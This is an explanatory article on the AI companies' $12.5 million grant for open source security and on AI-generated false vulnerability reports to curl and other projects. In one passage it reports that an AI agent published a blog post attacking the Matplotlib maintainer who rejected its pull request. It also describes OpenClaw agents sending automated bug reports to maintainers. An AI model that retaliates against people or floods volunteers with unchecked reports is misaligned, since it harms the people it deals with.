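# Criticism of the AI companies' $12.5 million grant for open source security

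## How open source projects handle security reports, and who pays

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use and change, and nearly every modern computer system depends on some of it. On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that houses many of the best-known open source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money was meant to help the people who maintain open source software cope with a surge of security reports, many of them AI-generated. Critics, including the French technology site Clubic and the Linux news site Tux Machines, replied that the funders had helped to create the surge, that the grant was public relations, and that the sum was tiny compared with the money going into AI. Even people who have never heard of an open source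 project use the software. According to IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026), Google's Android is a version of Linux, OpenAI runs its large models with Kubernetes (a system for managing programs across many machines), and Amazon's customers can run their cloud systems on Linux. If an overworked volunteer overlooks a serious flaw in such a project, the flaw stays in every product that relies on the project.

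That volunteer is a maintainer, a person who decides what goes into an open source project and answers reports about it. Some maintainers have employers who pay for the work, but many do not. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and is a fellow of the Linux Foundation, told IT Brew that the 500 most used open source projects usually have one to five developers each. He said the core Linux team could handle its own load, but these smaller teams could use the help. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022), from the code-hosting company GitHub, advises people who report flaws to avoid jargon, because the developer who receives the report often has no security background.

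### From private message to public notice

A vulnerability report tells a project that its code has a flaw an attacker could use. The sender may be a security firm, an academic, a hobbyist or someone using an AI tool. Reports are usually private because, as GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* warns, details that get out too soon can serve as "a blueprint for attackers". The finder and the maintainers keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready and then publish it, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that before any report arrives, maintainers publish a security policy, set up a channel for reports, choose a small team to handle them, arrange a way to write fixes privately, and list the people who need an early warning.

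When a report comes in, somebody has to triage it, which means reading it, trying to reproduce the flaw, and deciding whether it is real and how serious it is. The share of reports that describe a real vulnerability is the project's valid rate. A flood of reports hurts most at triage, because a plausible false report can take as long to check as a true one, and a maintainer cannot tell them apart without checking. According to the 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most of the bugs reported to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs whose reporters misunderstood what counts as a security problem. The team wants to hear privately about urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and that give an attacker some power they should not have on a correctly configured system. According to the same document, sending the team ordinary bugs does not get them fixed faster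 and uses up triage capacity that other reports need.

The curl project is one example of how a report is handled after it survives triage. curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices use it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security to Fix a Problem*. Under curl's *VULN DISCLOSURE POLICY*, as of version 8.17.0, the project's security team classifies the flaw, drafts a public advisory and assigns a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a unique identifier in a public catalogue of known flaws. Most projects have to ask an outside body for a number, but curl can issue its own. The team then writes the fix in a private copy of the code. If the flaw is of low or medium severity, the team may instead put the fix through the normal public route, without mentioning that it concerns security.

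In the last stage, under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team alerts a private mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, at most seven days before a release so that they can prepare their own updates. (An older edition of *Reporting vulnerabilities*, in the project's handbook Everything curl, allowed 14 days.) At most 48 hours before the release, the team merges the fix into the public code, where anyone can see it. Then it publishes the new version and the advisory together. Users remain vulnerable until they install the update, and attackers can read the advisory too.

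Each of these steps takes a person's time, including the clerical ones. IT Brew lists assigning CVE numbers among the slow tasks that popular projects may need help with. The kernel had 5,803 CVEs in 2025, 31% more than the year before, according to figures from the security company Mondoo cited by IT Brew. Attackers are known to have exploited one of them. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore a better guide to the maintainers' workload than to the danger.

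The rule that security reports start in private now has at least one large exception. In May 2026 the kernel developer Willy Tarreau added guidance that anyone who finds a Linux kernel bug with AI help must treat it as public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day, so secrecy protects little. The guidance still asks reporters to withhold the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the flaw) and share it privately if a maintainer asks.

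Some projects also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. A bounty gives skilled people a reason to examine code they would otherwise ignore. curl had one until January 2026. A separate organisation, the Internet Bug Bounty, handled the money, and reporters could claim their reward only once curl had finished with the flaw and published it. False reports earned nothing, but maintainers still spent unpaid hours rejecting them. Someone who sends many doubtful reports risks little beyond the effort of writing them, and AI tools have removed most of that effort.

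### Reports and code contributions

AI tools also create a second kind of work for maintainers. RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, uses the term AI slop for both unchecked pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist. LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026) also describes both kinds. Here, AI slop means only security reports that are false or worthless because the sender passed on AI output without checking it.

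Maintainers can defend themselves more easily against bad pull requests than against bad security reports. Most pull requests are public, so other contributors can help review them, and closing one leaves the software unchanged. FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services, warns in its guidelines that it may close AI-generated submissions and block the accounts behind them. Few people can see a private security report, and if they dismiss a true one, users remain exposed to a flaw that somebody else already knows about.

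The grant was for handling security reports. The Linux Foundation wrote of "an unprecedented influx of security findings", and AWS, one of the funders, said the money was meant to help projects with a surge in AI-generated and AI-enhanced vulnerability reports. Some of the coverage missed this. *AI Slop vs. Open Source*, from the German technology site heise online, presented the money as help against AI-generated change requests and blamed coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code for letting people without an IT background submit them. Its example of the damage was the end of curl's bug bounty, which paid for vulnerability reports, not change requests.

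The confusion between pull requests and security reports affects the critics' claim about cause. It is fair to criticize a company whose coding tool fills a project's queue with poor pull requests, but those pull requests don't establish where the false security reports came from. In a Linux Foundation survey covered in October 2026 by the French site Developpez.com, in *L'IA générative réduit de moitié le temps de codage open source*, 59% of maintainers said they were receiving more contributions, and an estimated 25% of incoming pull requests were slop. Those figures are informative about code review, but they don't measure what share of security reports are valid.

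### The Linux Foundation, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega

Three connected bodies stand between the funders and the maintainers. The largest, the Linux Foundation, supports more than 1,300 projects, including Linux and Kubernetes. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it forecast revenue of $311.3 million for the year, with $133.3 million from memberships and donations, $83.6 million from services to projects, $58.6 million from events, and most of the rest from training. It expected to spend $284.8 million, of which $8.4 million, or about 3%, was for the Linux kernel. That excludes what companies pay their own staff to work on Linux. The foundation's 23-member board included people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the funders had a say in running it before they made the grant.

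The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry body within the Linux Foundation, with 117 member organisations. It writes guides such as the one on disclosure, runs free courses, and supports shared security tools such as Sigstore, which lets users check where software came from. It gives out little money in its own name. Its technical council awarded a little over $660,000 to 14 initiatives in 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026).

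Alpha-Omega makes the sizeable grants. It began in February 2022 as an OpenSSF project, with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, according to its *Reports* page. AWS became the third regular backer, and by March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google DeepMind and the bank Citi were also backers. Alpha-Omega puts its annual budget at over $7 million. In its first four years it made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of somewhat under $300,000 each. It gave nearly $4.5 million in 2024. For 2025, OpenSSF reports $5.8 million across 14 projects, while the Linux Foundation's annual report lists 11 grants worth more than $4 million. Neither explains the difference, though they may have used different cutoff dates or counted different things.

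The donors' own staff choose where the donors' money goes. According to Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its leadership team consisted of one employee each from Microsoft, Google and AWS, together with Michael Winser, who co-founded the fund while at Google and has since left the company. All their significant decisions up to then had been unanimous. Over 91% of donations went to the recipients. That is a very low overhead, presumably partly because the donors employ three of the four leaders.

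Alpha-Omega's name refers to its two ways of working. The "Alpha" side gives grants to large organisations whose improvements reach many users. Much of this money pays for staff. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, had relied on three part-time volunteers who could only react to problems. With Alpha-Omega's support, it hired a security engineer and a software engineer. The Python Software Foundation also used the fund's support to employ a full-time security developer, Seth Larson. Other grants pay for audits. The operating system FreeBSD received $137,500, part of which paid for a review by the security firm Synacktiv. The review found flaws that could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take control of the host computer. These accounts come from the fund and its grantees, who have reason to present the results favourably, but the jobs and audit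 findings are concrete enough.

"Omega" stands for scale, and here the record is weaker. One of the fund's goals for 2024 was to have the 10,000 most important open source projects free of critical vulnerabilities. Its contractors scanned over 9,000 projects and reported just over 70 vulnerabilities and other bugs. Alpha-Omega had also hoped to spread better security practices among these projects, but says it "did not get this done". The maintainers of small projects, many of whom already worked nights and weekends, were reluctant to take on more. In January 2025, fourteen months before the grant, the fund concluded that adding money "isn't a quick fix".

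The successful grants went mostly to organisations that could already recruit and manage security staff, and Alpha-Omega chose them partly for that reason. This is a problem for a programme aimed at overloaded maintainers, because a project with two volunteers and no payroll cannot hire a security engineer, however large the grant. The approach that made the most progress with such projects in 2024 was slow and relied on personal contact. Maintainers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, looked through the more than 700 other projects it depends on, picked 16, and began contacting the people who ran them.

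## False AI-written reports before the grant, 2023 to mid-March 2026

curl has the fullest public record of false AI-written reports, mostly because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the project's report counts and blogs about the worst cases. His record starts before chatbots. curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019, and 112 reports arrived in the first year, of which six described real security problems, as Stenberg wrote in *curl's bug bounty one year in* (2020). Many people complained that anyone could edit the project's wiki. The team quickly dismissed roughly 80% of the reports because they concerned things the bounty explicitly excluded.

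### The first fabricated reports

In autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to disclose a high-severity flaw, someone wrongly reported that the code changes had already leaked onto the internet. The report came through HackerOne, the platform where curl ran its bounty. Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the report mixed details of older flaws into something with no connection to reality. The sender said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which made the report easy to dismiss.

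On 28 December 2023 a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow (a bug in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there) in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. This report was harder to judge than the previous one because it was neat, was written in good English and included a proposed fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on the platform. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, received a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure.

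Stenberg described the problem as "Better crap is worse". curl had received 415 reports by then and confirmed 64 of them, and the bad ones had rarely wasted much of the team's time. In October 2024 he still considered the bounty a great success. He wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) that the team could usually dismiss rubbish in a few minutes, but a long and good-looking false report could take far longer to debunk. He warned that enough of these could halt other work on the project.

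### Anatomy of a false report

On 4 May 2025 the HackerOne user evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, described what looked like a serious flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. HTTP/3 carries data in separate streams. The report claimed that a malicious server could make two streams depend on each other, which would corrupt curl's memory and perhaps let an attacker run their own code.

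The report instructed the maintainers to download an existing HTTP/3 server program written in Python, apply a supplied patch to make it malicious, and connect to it with curl 8.13.0. They were to run curl inside GDB, a debugger that can pause a program and examine its memory, and set a breakpoint (a place where the program stops) on a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The report showed the crash they should expect there and gave the contents of one of the processor's registers, the value 41 repeated eight times. Because 41 is the code for the letter A, and the malicious server was supposed to send long runs of As, the register's contents looked like proof that the attacker's data had ended up somewhere it shouldn't be.

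The function does not exist in curl, so a debugger could not have stopped there. The debugger session, the crash and the register contents were all invented. Stenberg wrote "Nothing in this report is real" in the slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), a talk at FOSDEM, the annual open source conference in Brussels.

A careful reader could have found other oddities in the report. A comment in the server code gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop below it opens 50. The line for the author's name is blank, and the section on impact contains only the words "Summary: 1". But a maintainer who receives a report of a possible remote attack looks at the attack first. In the talk, Stenberg recalled that the function's name appeared about 500 lines into the report, and that he had wasted far too much time before he checked the details. For years maintainers had needed to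 press people for more information, but this sender had supplied a patch, a debugger transcript and a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

Stenberg's signs that a chatbot wrote a report include excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles and a great many bullet points, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of the talk for the Linux news site LWN. Another sign is that the sender answers a follow-up question with an apology and another long answer, because they are just passing messages between the maintainer and the chatbot. None of these signs proves that a report is false. Stenberg himself pointed out after the WebSocket case that people with a real finding may use AI to write better English.

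### How many reports were real

Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote on the bounty's fifth anniversary in April 2024 that it had received 439 reports, 69 of them real vulnerabilities. A sixth-anniversary post gave totals of 520 reports and 78 real vulnerabilities. Subtracting each set of totals from the next gives the figures for each period. The last two rows come from his later posts.

| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Valid rate |
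|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5% |
| April 2020 to April 2024 | 327 | 63 | 19% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | 81 | 9 | 11% |
| January to early July 2025 | about two a week | not given | about 5% |
| All of 2025 | more than double the rate of earlier years | not given | below 5% |

The number of reports to curl hardly changed until April 2025. The project got about 82 a year from 2020 to 2024 and 81 in the year after that, and over the six years its team had marked only 11 as AI slop. The share of reports that were valid was already lower in that last year, though with only nine real vulnerabilities the drop could be partly chance. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg also dates the start of the decline to the second half of 2024 and says it accelerated badly in 2025.

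The number of reports then rose. In one week of July 2025 curl received eight. Stenberg counted seven in seven days in the 21 November 2025 edition of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, and twelve on HackerOne, none of them confirmed, in the 20 December edition. On his first Monday back at work in January 2026, he received about seven and spent the day reading them and arguing with the senders.

It is hard to establish how much of this was due to AI. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% were genuine. Some of the remaining three quarters would have been ordinary bugs. Others were what he called "human slop", bad reports that he couldn't immediately tie to AI, although he often suspected it. By early 2026 he estimated that slop made up 30% to 70% of submissions, a wide range that mostly reflects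 how hard slop is to measure. He also suggested an explanation unrelated to AI, which is that people may already have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years.

The valid rate also leaves out some of the better reports from December 2025, because it covers HackerOne and they came by email. According to the weekly email of 13 December 2025, people had used AI-powered tools to find all three of the vulnerabilities curl was then waiting to publish. Stenberg wrote in *A curl 2025 review* (2025) that two security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, had been sending in the output of their AI code analysers, and that curl had fixed several hundred bugs as a result. AI slop was swamping the team during the same months. The useful reports were better mainly because somebody competent had checked the AI's output.

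### Minutes to write, hours to refute

Before chatbots, finding a flaw to report usually took hours, which discouraged people who had nothing to report. Now someone can ask a chatbot for a vulnerability and an alarming write-up, and submit the report within minutes.

A bounty makes that worth trying. curl offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Suppose that one careless report in fifty is right and earns $500. Each report then earns $10 on average, which comes to $60 an hour for somebody who spends ten minutes on it and $1.25 an hour for somebody who spends eight hours. These odds are invented, but at any given odds, spending less time on each report earns more per hour.

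HackerOne penalized bad reports by lowering the reputation of users whose reports a project rejected. This mattered to professionals with a record to protect, but a newcomer could avoid the penalty by opening another account.

The project bears the cost. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each. That makes between 1.5 and 12 person-hours per report. What the team wants from this work is real vulnerabilities, so the useful measure is the time it spends for each one it finds:

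**triage hours per real vulnerability = person-hours per report ÷ valid rate**

If 5% of reports are valid, the team has to review twenty on average to find one vulnerability. At 3 person-hours per report, that takes 60 person-hours, 57 of them spent on reports that turn out not to describe a vulnerability. At the older rate of 15%, it would have taken 20 person-hours. With Stenberg's lowest and highest figures for the time per report, the total at 5% ranges from 30 to 240 person-hours, not including the time to write a fix.

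The time spent per report matters as much as the valid rate. In curl's first year, the valid rate was also about 5%. If the team dismissed 80% of the reports in five minutes each and spent 3 person-hours on each of the rest, the average was about 40 minutes, and finding a real vulnerability took roughly 12 person-hours. AI slop could not be dismissed as quickly, because it looked like the kind of report that deserves three hours.

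Most of those hours came from people with little time to spare. Stenberg works on curl full time, so he could lose three hours and still get other things done. He wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, so a single false report could use up all of them.

Outside open source, too, reviewing AI findings can cost far more than producing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in October 2026, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The business that ran the scan presumably also paid for the review, whereas open source maintainers review the findings from strangers' scans for free.

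### The end of curl's bounty

Stenberg tried less drastic measures first. In 2025 he added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI, and began banning anyone who sent slop, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The question worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could come back under another name. The curl project also published the bad reports to embarrass their senders. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that this had made some genuine researchers double-check their work, but they were not the ones sending slop.

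Readers repeatedly suggested charging a fee to submit a report and refunding it if the report proved genuine. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would shut out some people who had found real flaws.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty, which had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. It accepted claims until the end of the month. As well as AI slop, he blamed a decline in the reports that people apparently wrote themselves, and a growing tendency to exaggerate small findings instead of helping to fix them. According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, which had overloaded the team.

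The evidence that money was the main cause is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly over the previous four quarters while curl's rose sharply. If bounties and chatbots were enough to cause a sharp rise, those projects should have had one too. Stenberg said he didn't know why curl was worse affected. A member of the FOSDEM audience told him about a project that had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Stenberg also noticed that people he banned were often upset, as if they sincerely believed they had been helping, and ending a bounty would do nothing to discourage them.

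Nor did the first weeks without a bounty settle the question. On 4 February Stenberg thought the change might not make much difference. By the weekly email of 12 February 2026 the number of reports had gone down, although slop had already turned up in the new inbox. Two weeks later, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the inflow had "dried out substantially". On 13 March, four days before the grant, another edition of *Daniel's week* called it far too early for firm conclusions and said only that slop may have become less frequent. curl had confused its own experiment by leaving HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting system at the same moment, so some of the drop may have come from people not knowing where to send things. (The reports that curl received from March onward were very different, and mostly good.)

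The move to GitHub lasted a month. Stenberg published a list of 15 complaints about its reporting system. curl couldn't publish rejected reports there, label them as slop, or block a sender directly from the report. GitHub also emailed the full text of each confidential report to the team, with no way to turn that off. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. About three weeks after Stenberg published his list, GitHub was among the companies giving money to help maintainers cope with security reports, though it could have provided better reporting tools without any grant.

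### Other projects, and OpenClaw

The Linux kernel was getting false reports too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, complained of several a week from people whose AI tools could not read the C programming language properly and who had not tested the changes they proposed. The technology journalist Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols had warned about false reports in February 2025, before curl's numbers rose sharply, in *How Fake Security Reports Are Swamping Open-Source Projects, Thanks to AI* (2025). He also warned about bogus patches, which may not work or may introduce new vulnerabilities or backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

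By early 2026, AI could send bug reports with almost no human involvement. OpenClaw is an open source AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks by itself. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, published on 10 March 2026, it let almost anyone have an agent search open source projects for bugs and send the reports to maintainers automatically. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Axios that many of the people now submitting reports didn't know enough to answer questions about them.

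Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now getting hundreds at once. He estimated that each report took two to eight hours of work, in line with Stenberg's figures. At that rate, 100 reports would take one person between five and 20 weeks, working 40 hours a week.

These estimates come from Robinson alone, and Axios does not name the projects that received hundreds of reports. His organisation, OpenSSF, also had an interest in the subject, since it was one of the bodies handling the grant a week later. But his figure for a normal week agrees with what curl recorded in the first half of 2025, so at least that baseline is credible. Axios added that the surge in reports was still concentrated on the biggest projects, which have the most people to deal with it. James Ranson, who maintains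 a smaller project, Trickster, said he and others were "just praying" that they wouldn't be next.

Axios also reported that AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws. Aisle's agent had found three that year in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open source libraries. Anthropic and OpenAI had each launched automated code security products within the previous month. Maintainers could therefore expect more reports of real flaws, which they would need to fix, as well as more false reports.

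### Early complaints about the AI companies

People were already blaming AI companies before the grant. On 16 February 2026 the developer and video maker Jeff Geerling published *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*. He manages over 300 open source projects and had seen more AI slop in the pull requests he received. He cited the fall in the share of reports to curl that were valid, from 15% to 5%. OpenAI had just hired the creator of OpenClaw to work on "bringing agents to everyone", which Geerling expected to make the problem worse. He wrote that code reviewers do not have infinite resources, "unlike AI companies", and asked how many other things those companies would destroy before they had to pay their dues.

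Geerling's facts about curl were right, but they don't support all his conclusions. He said himself that curl dropped its bounty before OpenClaw's release, so OpenClaw can't explain what happened to curl in 2025. His other main example was Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib. Shambaugh had turned down an AI agent's contribution, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. That dispute began with a pull request, so it isn't evidence about security reports. Geerling also thought that AI-generated code had stopped getting much better, and that slop was becoming easier to produce but no better. The security reports curl received from the following month onward went against that prediction.

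Stenberg criticized the companies more narrowly, for marketing that he thought had convinced people that a chatbot could find security flaws on request. He predicted in his FOSDEM slides that AI companies would "continue selling the myths". But he put most of the blame on the people who passed on the output without checking it. In the same talk he alluded to an unnamed, very big technology company that had overloaded a small open source project with AI-generated reports that were legitimate.

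## What the Linux Foundation announced on 17 March 2026

In its release, the Linux Foundation named seven donors: OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft, GitHub, Google and Google DeepMind. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF were to manage the $12.5 million and spend it on "long-term, sustainable security solutions" for open source communities. They would work directly with maintainers, make new security tools practical for them, and fit those tools into each project's existing workflow. The foundation justified the grant by saying that AI had sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, while maintainers lacked the resources and tools to triage and fix them.

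Alpha-Omega's Michael Winser made the most ambitious promise, saying the fund would bring "maintainer-centric AI security assistance" to hundreds of thousands of projects. He did not explain the phrase in the release. In a podcast four months later, OpenSSF's *Turning AI into the Ultimate Open Source Maintainer Power Tool* (2026), he described AI tools that maintainers control and use on their own terms to find and fix flaws. Alpha-Omega had made only a little over 70 grants in four years, so the assistance could hardly have meant grants for hundreds of thousands of projects. It had to consist mostly of software and written guidance, which cost little to share with each additional project.

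Alpha-Omega set three smaller targets the same day in *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. The first is to help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws quickly. The second is to help at least 10,000 critical projects apply advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get the same capabilities. The third is for at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and be able to use them. The 10,000-project target is easier to meet than the fund's 2024 goal of having that many projects free of critical vulnerabilities, because a project now counts if it uses the tools, whether or not they make its code safer.

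The 10,000-project objective also depends on defenders getting a head start. AWS wrote on the same day that potential attackers had "equal access to powerful AI models". If so, only models not yet released to the public could give defenders a head start. Three weeks later, Anthropic held back a model for this purpose.

The organisations described the purpose of the money differently. OpenSSF wanted to help maintainers triage and process the AI-generated reports they were already receiving. AWS wrote of helping them confirm and fix real vulnerabilities while filtering out poor submissions. Alpha-Omega's objectives are mainly about finding and fixing flaws. The difference matters to maintainers who already have many reports to handle, because a good filter saves triage time immediately, whereas a tool that finds more flaws makes more work at first. Such a tool helps later if maintainers fix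 those flaws before strangers report them. Winser made roughly this case for the tools in July, when he also admitted that he did not have all the right answers.

The Linux Foundation's release doesn't mention false reports, only "findings", which could be true or false. AWS and Alpha-Omega were blunter in their own posts, and both used the term "AI slop".

### Seven names, five companies

GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so the seven names in the release represent five companies or corporate groups. Several of the funders also counted this way. AWS named itself, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's post, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026), listed "Microsoft/GitHub" as a single entry. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Invest $12.5 Million in Open Source Security* named all seven in its text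 but only five in the line under its headline. The longer list is accurate, but it makes the coalition look broader than it was.

AWS was the only funder to disclose its share in the release. It gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. An equal split among the seven funders would have been about $1.79 million each, so a reasonable guess is that each of the five groups gave $2.5 million.

Some evidence supports the guess. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that it had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. The amount matches AWS's, and the recipients and route match those of the March grant. Microsoft and Google also each gave $2.5 million in an earlier funding round for Alpha-Omega, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members, Veteran Cybersecurity Expert as General Manager*.

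However, Anthropic did not say that its $2.5 million was the money announced in March. It listed the donation among its commitments to Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was very good at finding vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), also presented the donation this way in *Introducing Project Glasswing* and did not mention the March grant. Anthropic may have given $2.5 million twice within three weeks, but more likely it announced one donation twice. Anyone adding up what AI companies have given to open source security should be careful not to count it twice.

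Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026) mentions contributions to open source security initiatives but gives no amount. An equal five-way split is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

It is harder to work out how much of the $12.5 million was new. Google, Microsoft and AWS already funded Alpha-Omega, while AWS described Anthropic and OpenAI as new members. AWS called its $2.5 million "additional" and said it was increasing its investment. Google wrote of a new commitment, but neither Google nor Microsoft said whether the money came on top of what they would normally have given that year. If Google's and Microsoft's money replaced their usual contributions, and each company gave an equal share, Alpha-Omega could have expected $5 million of the total anyway.

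### What the announcement left out

The Linux Foundation did not say when the spending would start or how long the money was meant to last. The funders' wording doesn't clarify this, since they call the same sum a grant, an investment, a commitment and a pledge. Alpha-Omega said it spent over $7 million in the previous year. At that rate, $12.5 million would last at most about 21 months without other funding. The announcement is also compatible with spreading the money over five years, which would add $2.5 million a year and make for a very different programme.

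No one published a budget. The release does not show how the money would be split between Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, or between people and AI tools. The second split matters because several of the funders sell AI tools. If a project spends its grant on access to a funder's model, some of the donation goes back to the donor as revenue. Nothing in the release prevents this or requires anyone to disclose it.

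Alpha-Omega can produce such a breakdown, at least afterwards. For 2025 it reported over $3.5 million for security engineers at major open source foundations, $1.75 million for package registries (the services from which developers download ready-made code), and $1.25 million for more than 60 security audits. In the podcast, Winser described the same three categories and a fourth for experiments. It was reasonable in March to expect that much of the new money would also go on staff, and some of it did. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes one such job, initially for six months.

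The organisations also gave no criteria for choosing projects, beyond calling them "critical". AWS wrote that the investing companies, working with maintainers and others, could make sure the money reached the most critical projects and initiatives. This leaves much of the choice to the fund's leadership team. Alpha-Omega lists seven people on that team, five of whom work for funders: two for AWS, two for Microsoft and one for Google. The fund's earlier grants suggest that they often choose good projects, but a maintainer whom the fund turned down would have no published standard to appeal to.

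Winser did describe an informal test, in which the fund asks whether a project has had a recent security audit and then watches how its team responds to one. He thinks a team that wants money for an attractive new feature but sees no need for an audit is probably not ready. This is a sensible way to judge teams that have already approached the fund, but the fund can't use it to find 10,000 projects, most of which presumably never will.

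Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF said, in almost the same words, that people should judge success by whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk, fix serious vulnerabilities faster and strengthen the software supply chain (the components and tools from which developers build their programs). The speed of fixing is the easiest of these to measure, but neither organisation published a figure for how long fixes were taking in March, so there was nothing to compare later results with. Alpha-Omega's targets of 10,000 projects and 100,000 maintainers can be checked, but they have no deadline, so nobody can say the fund has missed them.

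In July Winser said that Alpha-Omega measured its impact "anecdotally", and that this was good enough for now. He compared measuring it precisely to measuring software developers' productivity, which he called a very dangerous road. His caution is reasonable, because a fund that counted vulnerabilities found would reward people for finding trivial ones. The fund also asks the organisations it supports for monthly reports, which it puts in a public repository. Outsiders can therefore see what work the money paid for, which is more than many donors offer, even if they can't tell how much safer the software became.

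Finally, the release omits any commitment from any of the seven funders to change their own chatbots, coding agents or reporting platforms so that these produce or pass on fewer bad reports. An AI company could, for example, have promised to make its chatbot tell users to reproduce a suspected flaw before reporting it. The Linux Foundation did include a warning from Greg Kroah-Hartman that grant funding alone would not solve the problem.

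### What the funders offered separately

GitHub was the only funder to announce a change to a product through which low-quality vulnerability reports arrived. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, it said it was investing in its private vulnerability reporting system to reduce the burden of these reports. The curl project had abandoned that system about two weeks earlier. GitHub did not name the features it would add or give a date, so maintainers could not tell whether the changes would address Stenberg's complaints.

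In the same post, GitHub listed "an additional $5.5 million in Azure credits and funding" for its own Secure Open Source Fund, which has different partners and its own training programme. This money is separate from the joint $12.5 million commitment. Azure is the cloud computing service of Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, and credits are prepaid use of it.

GitHub didn't say how much of the $5.5 million was cash, but its terms allow an estimate. Each project in the fund's next session, due in late April, would get $10,000, $100,000 in Azure credits, the AI coding assistant Copilot Pro and three weeks of security education. *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*, GitHub's later account of that session, reports 50 projects and an investment of more than $500,000. At those rates, 50 projects would get $500,000 in cash and $5 million in credits. That adds up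 to exactly $5.5 million, so about $5 million of the total was probably credits.

Credits help a project that needs to run large automated tests, but they can't pay a maintainer to read reports. The cash was also modest and came in stages, with $6,000 during the three-week course and $2,000 at each of two later security checks. Some of it may have come from GitHub's financial partners in the fund, which include American Express, Shopify and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

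One of the 50 projects was OpenClaw, the AI agent that had let almost anyone send automated bug reports to maintainers. GitHub invited it because it was the fastest-growing open source project on the platform. By the end of the session, OpenClaw's team had written a plan for responding to security incidents and checked its automated workflows. Those steps protect OpenClaw and the people who run it, but GitHub did not mention any limit on the reports that OpenClaw agents send to other projects.

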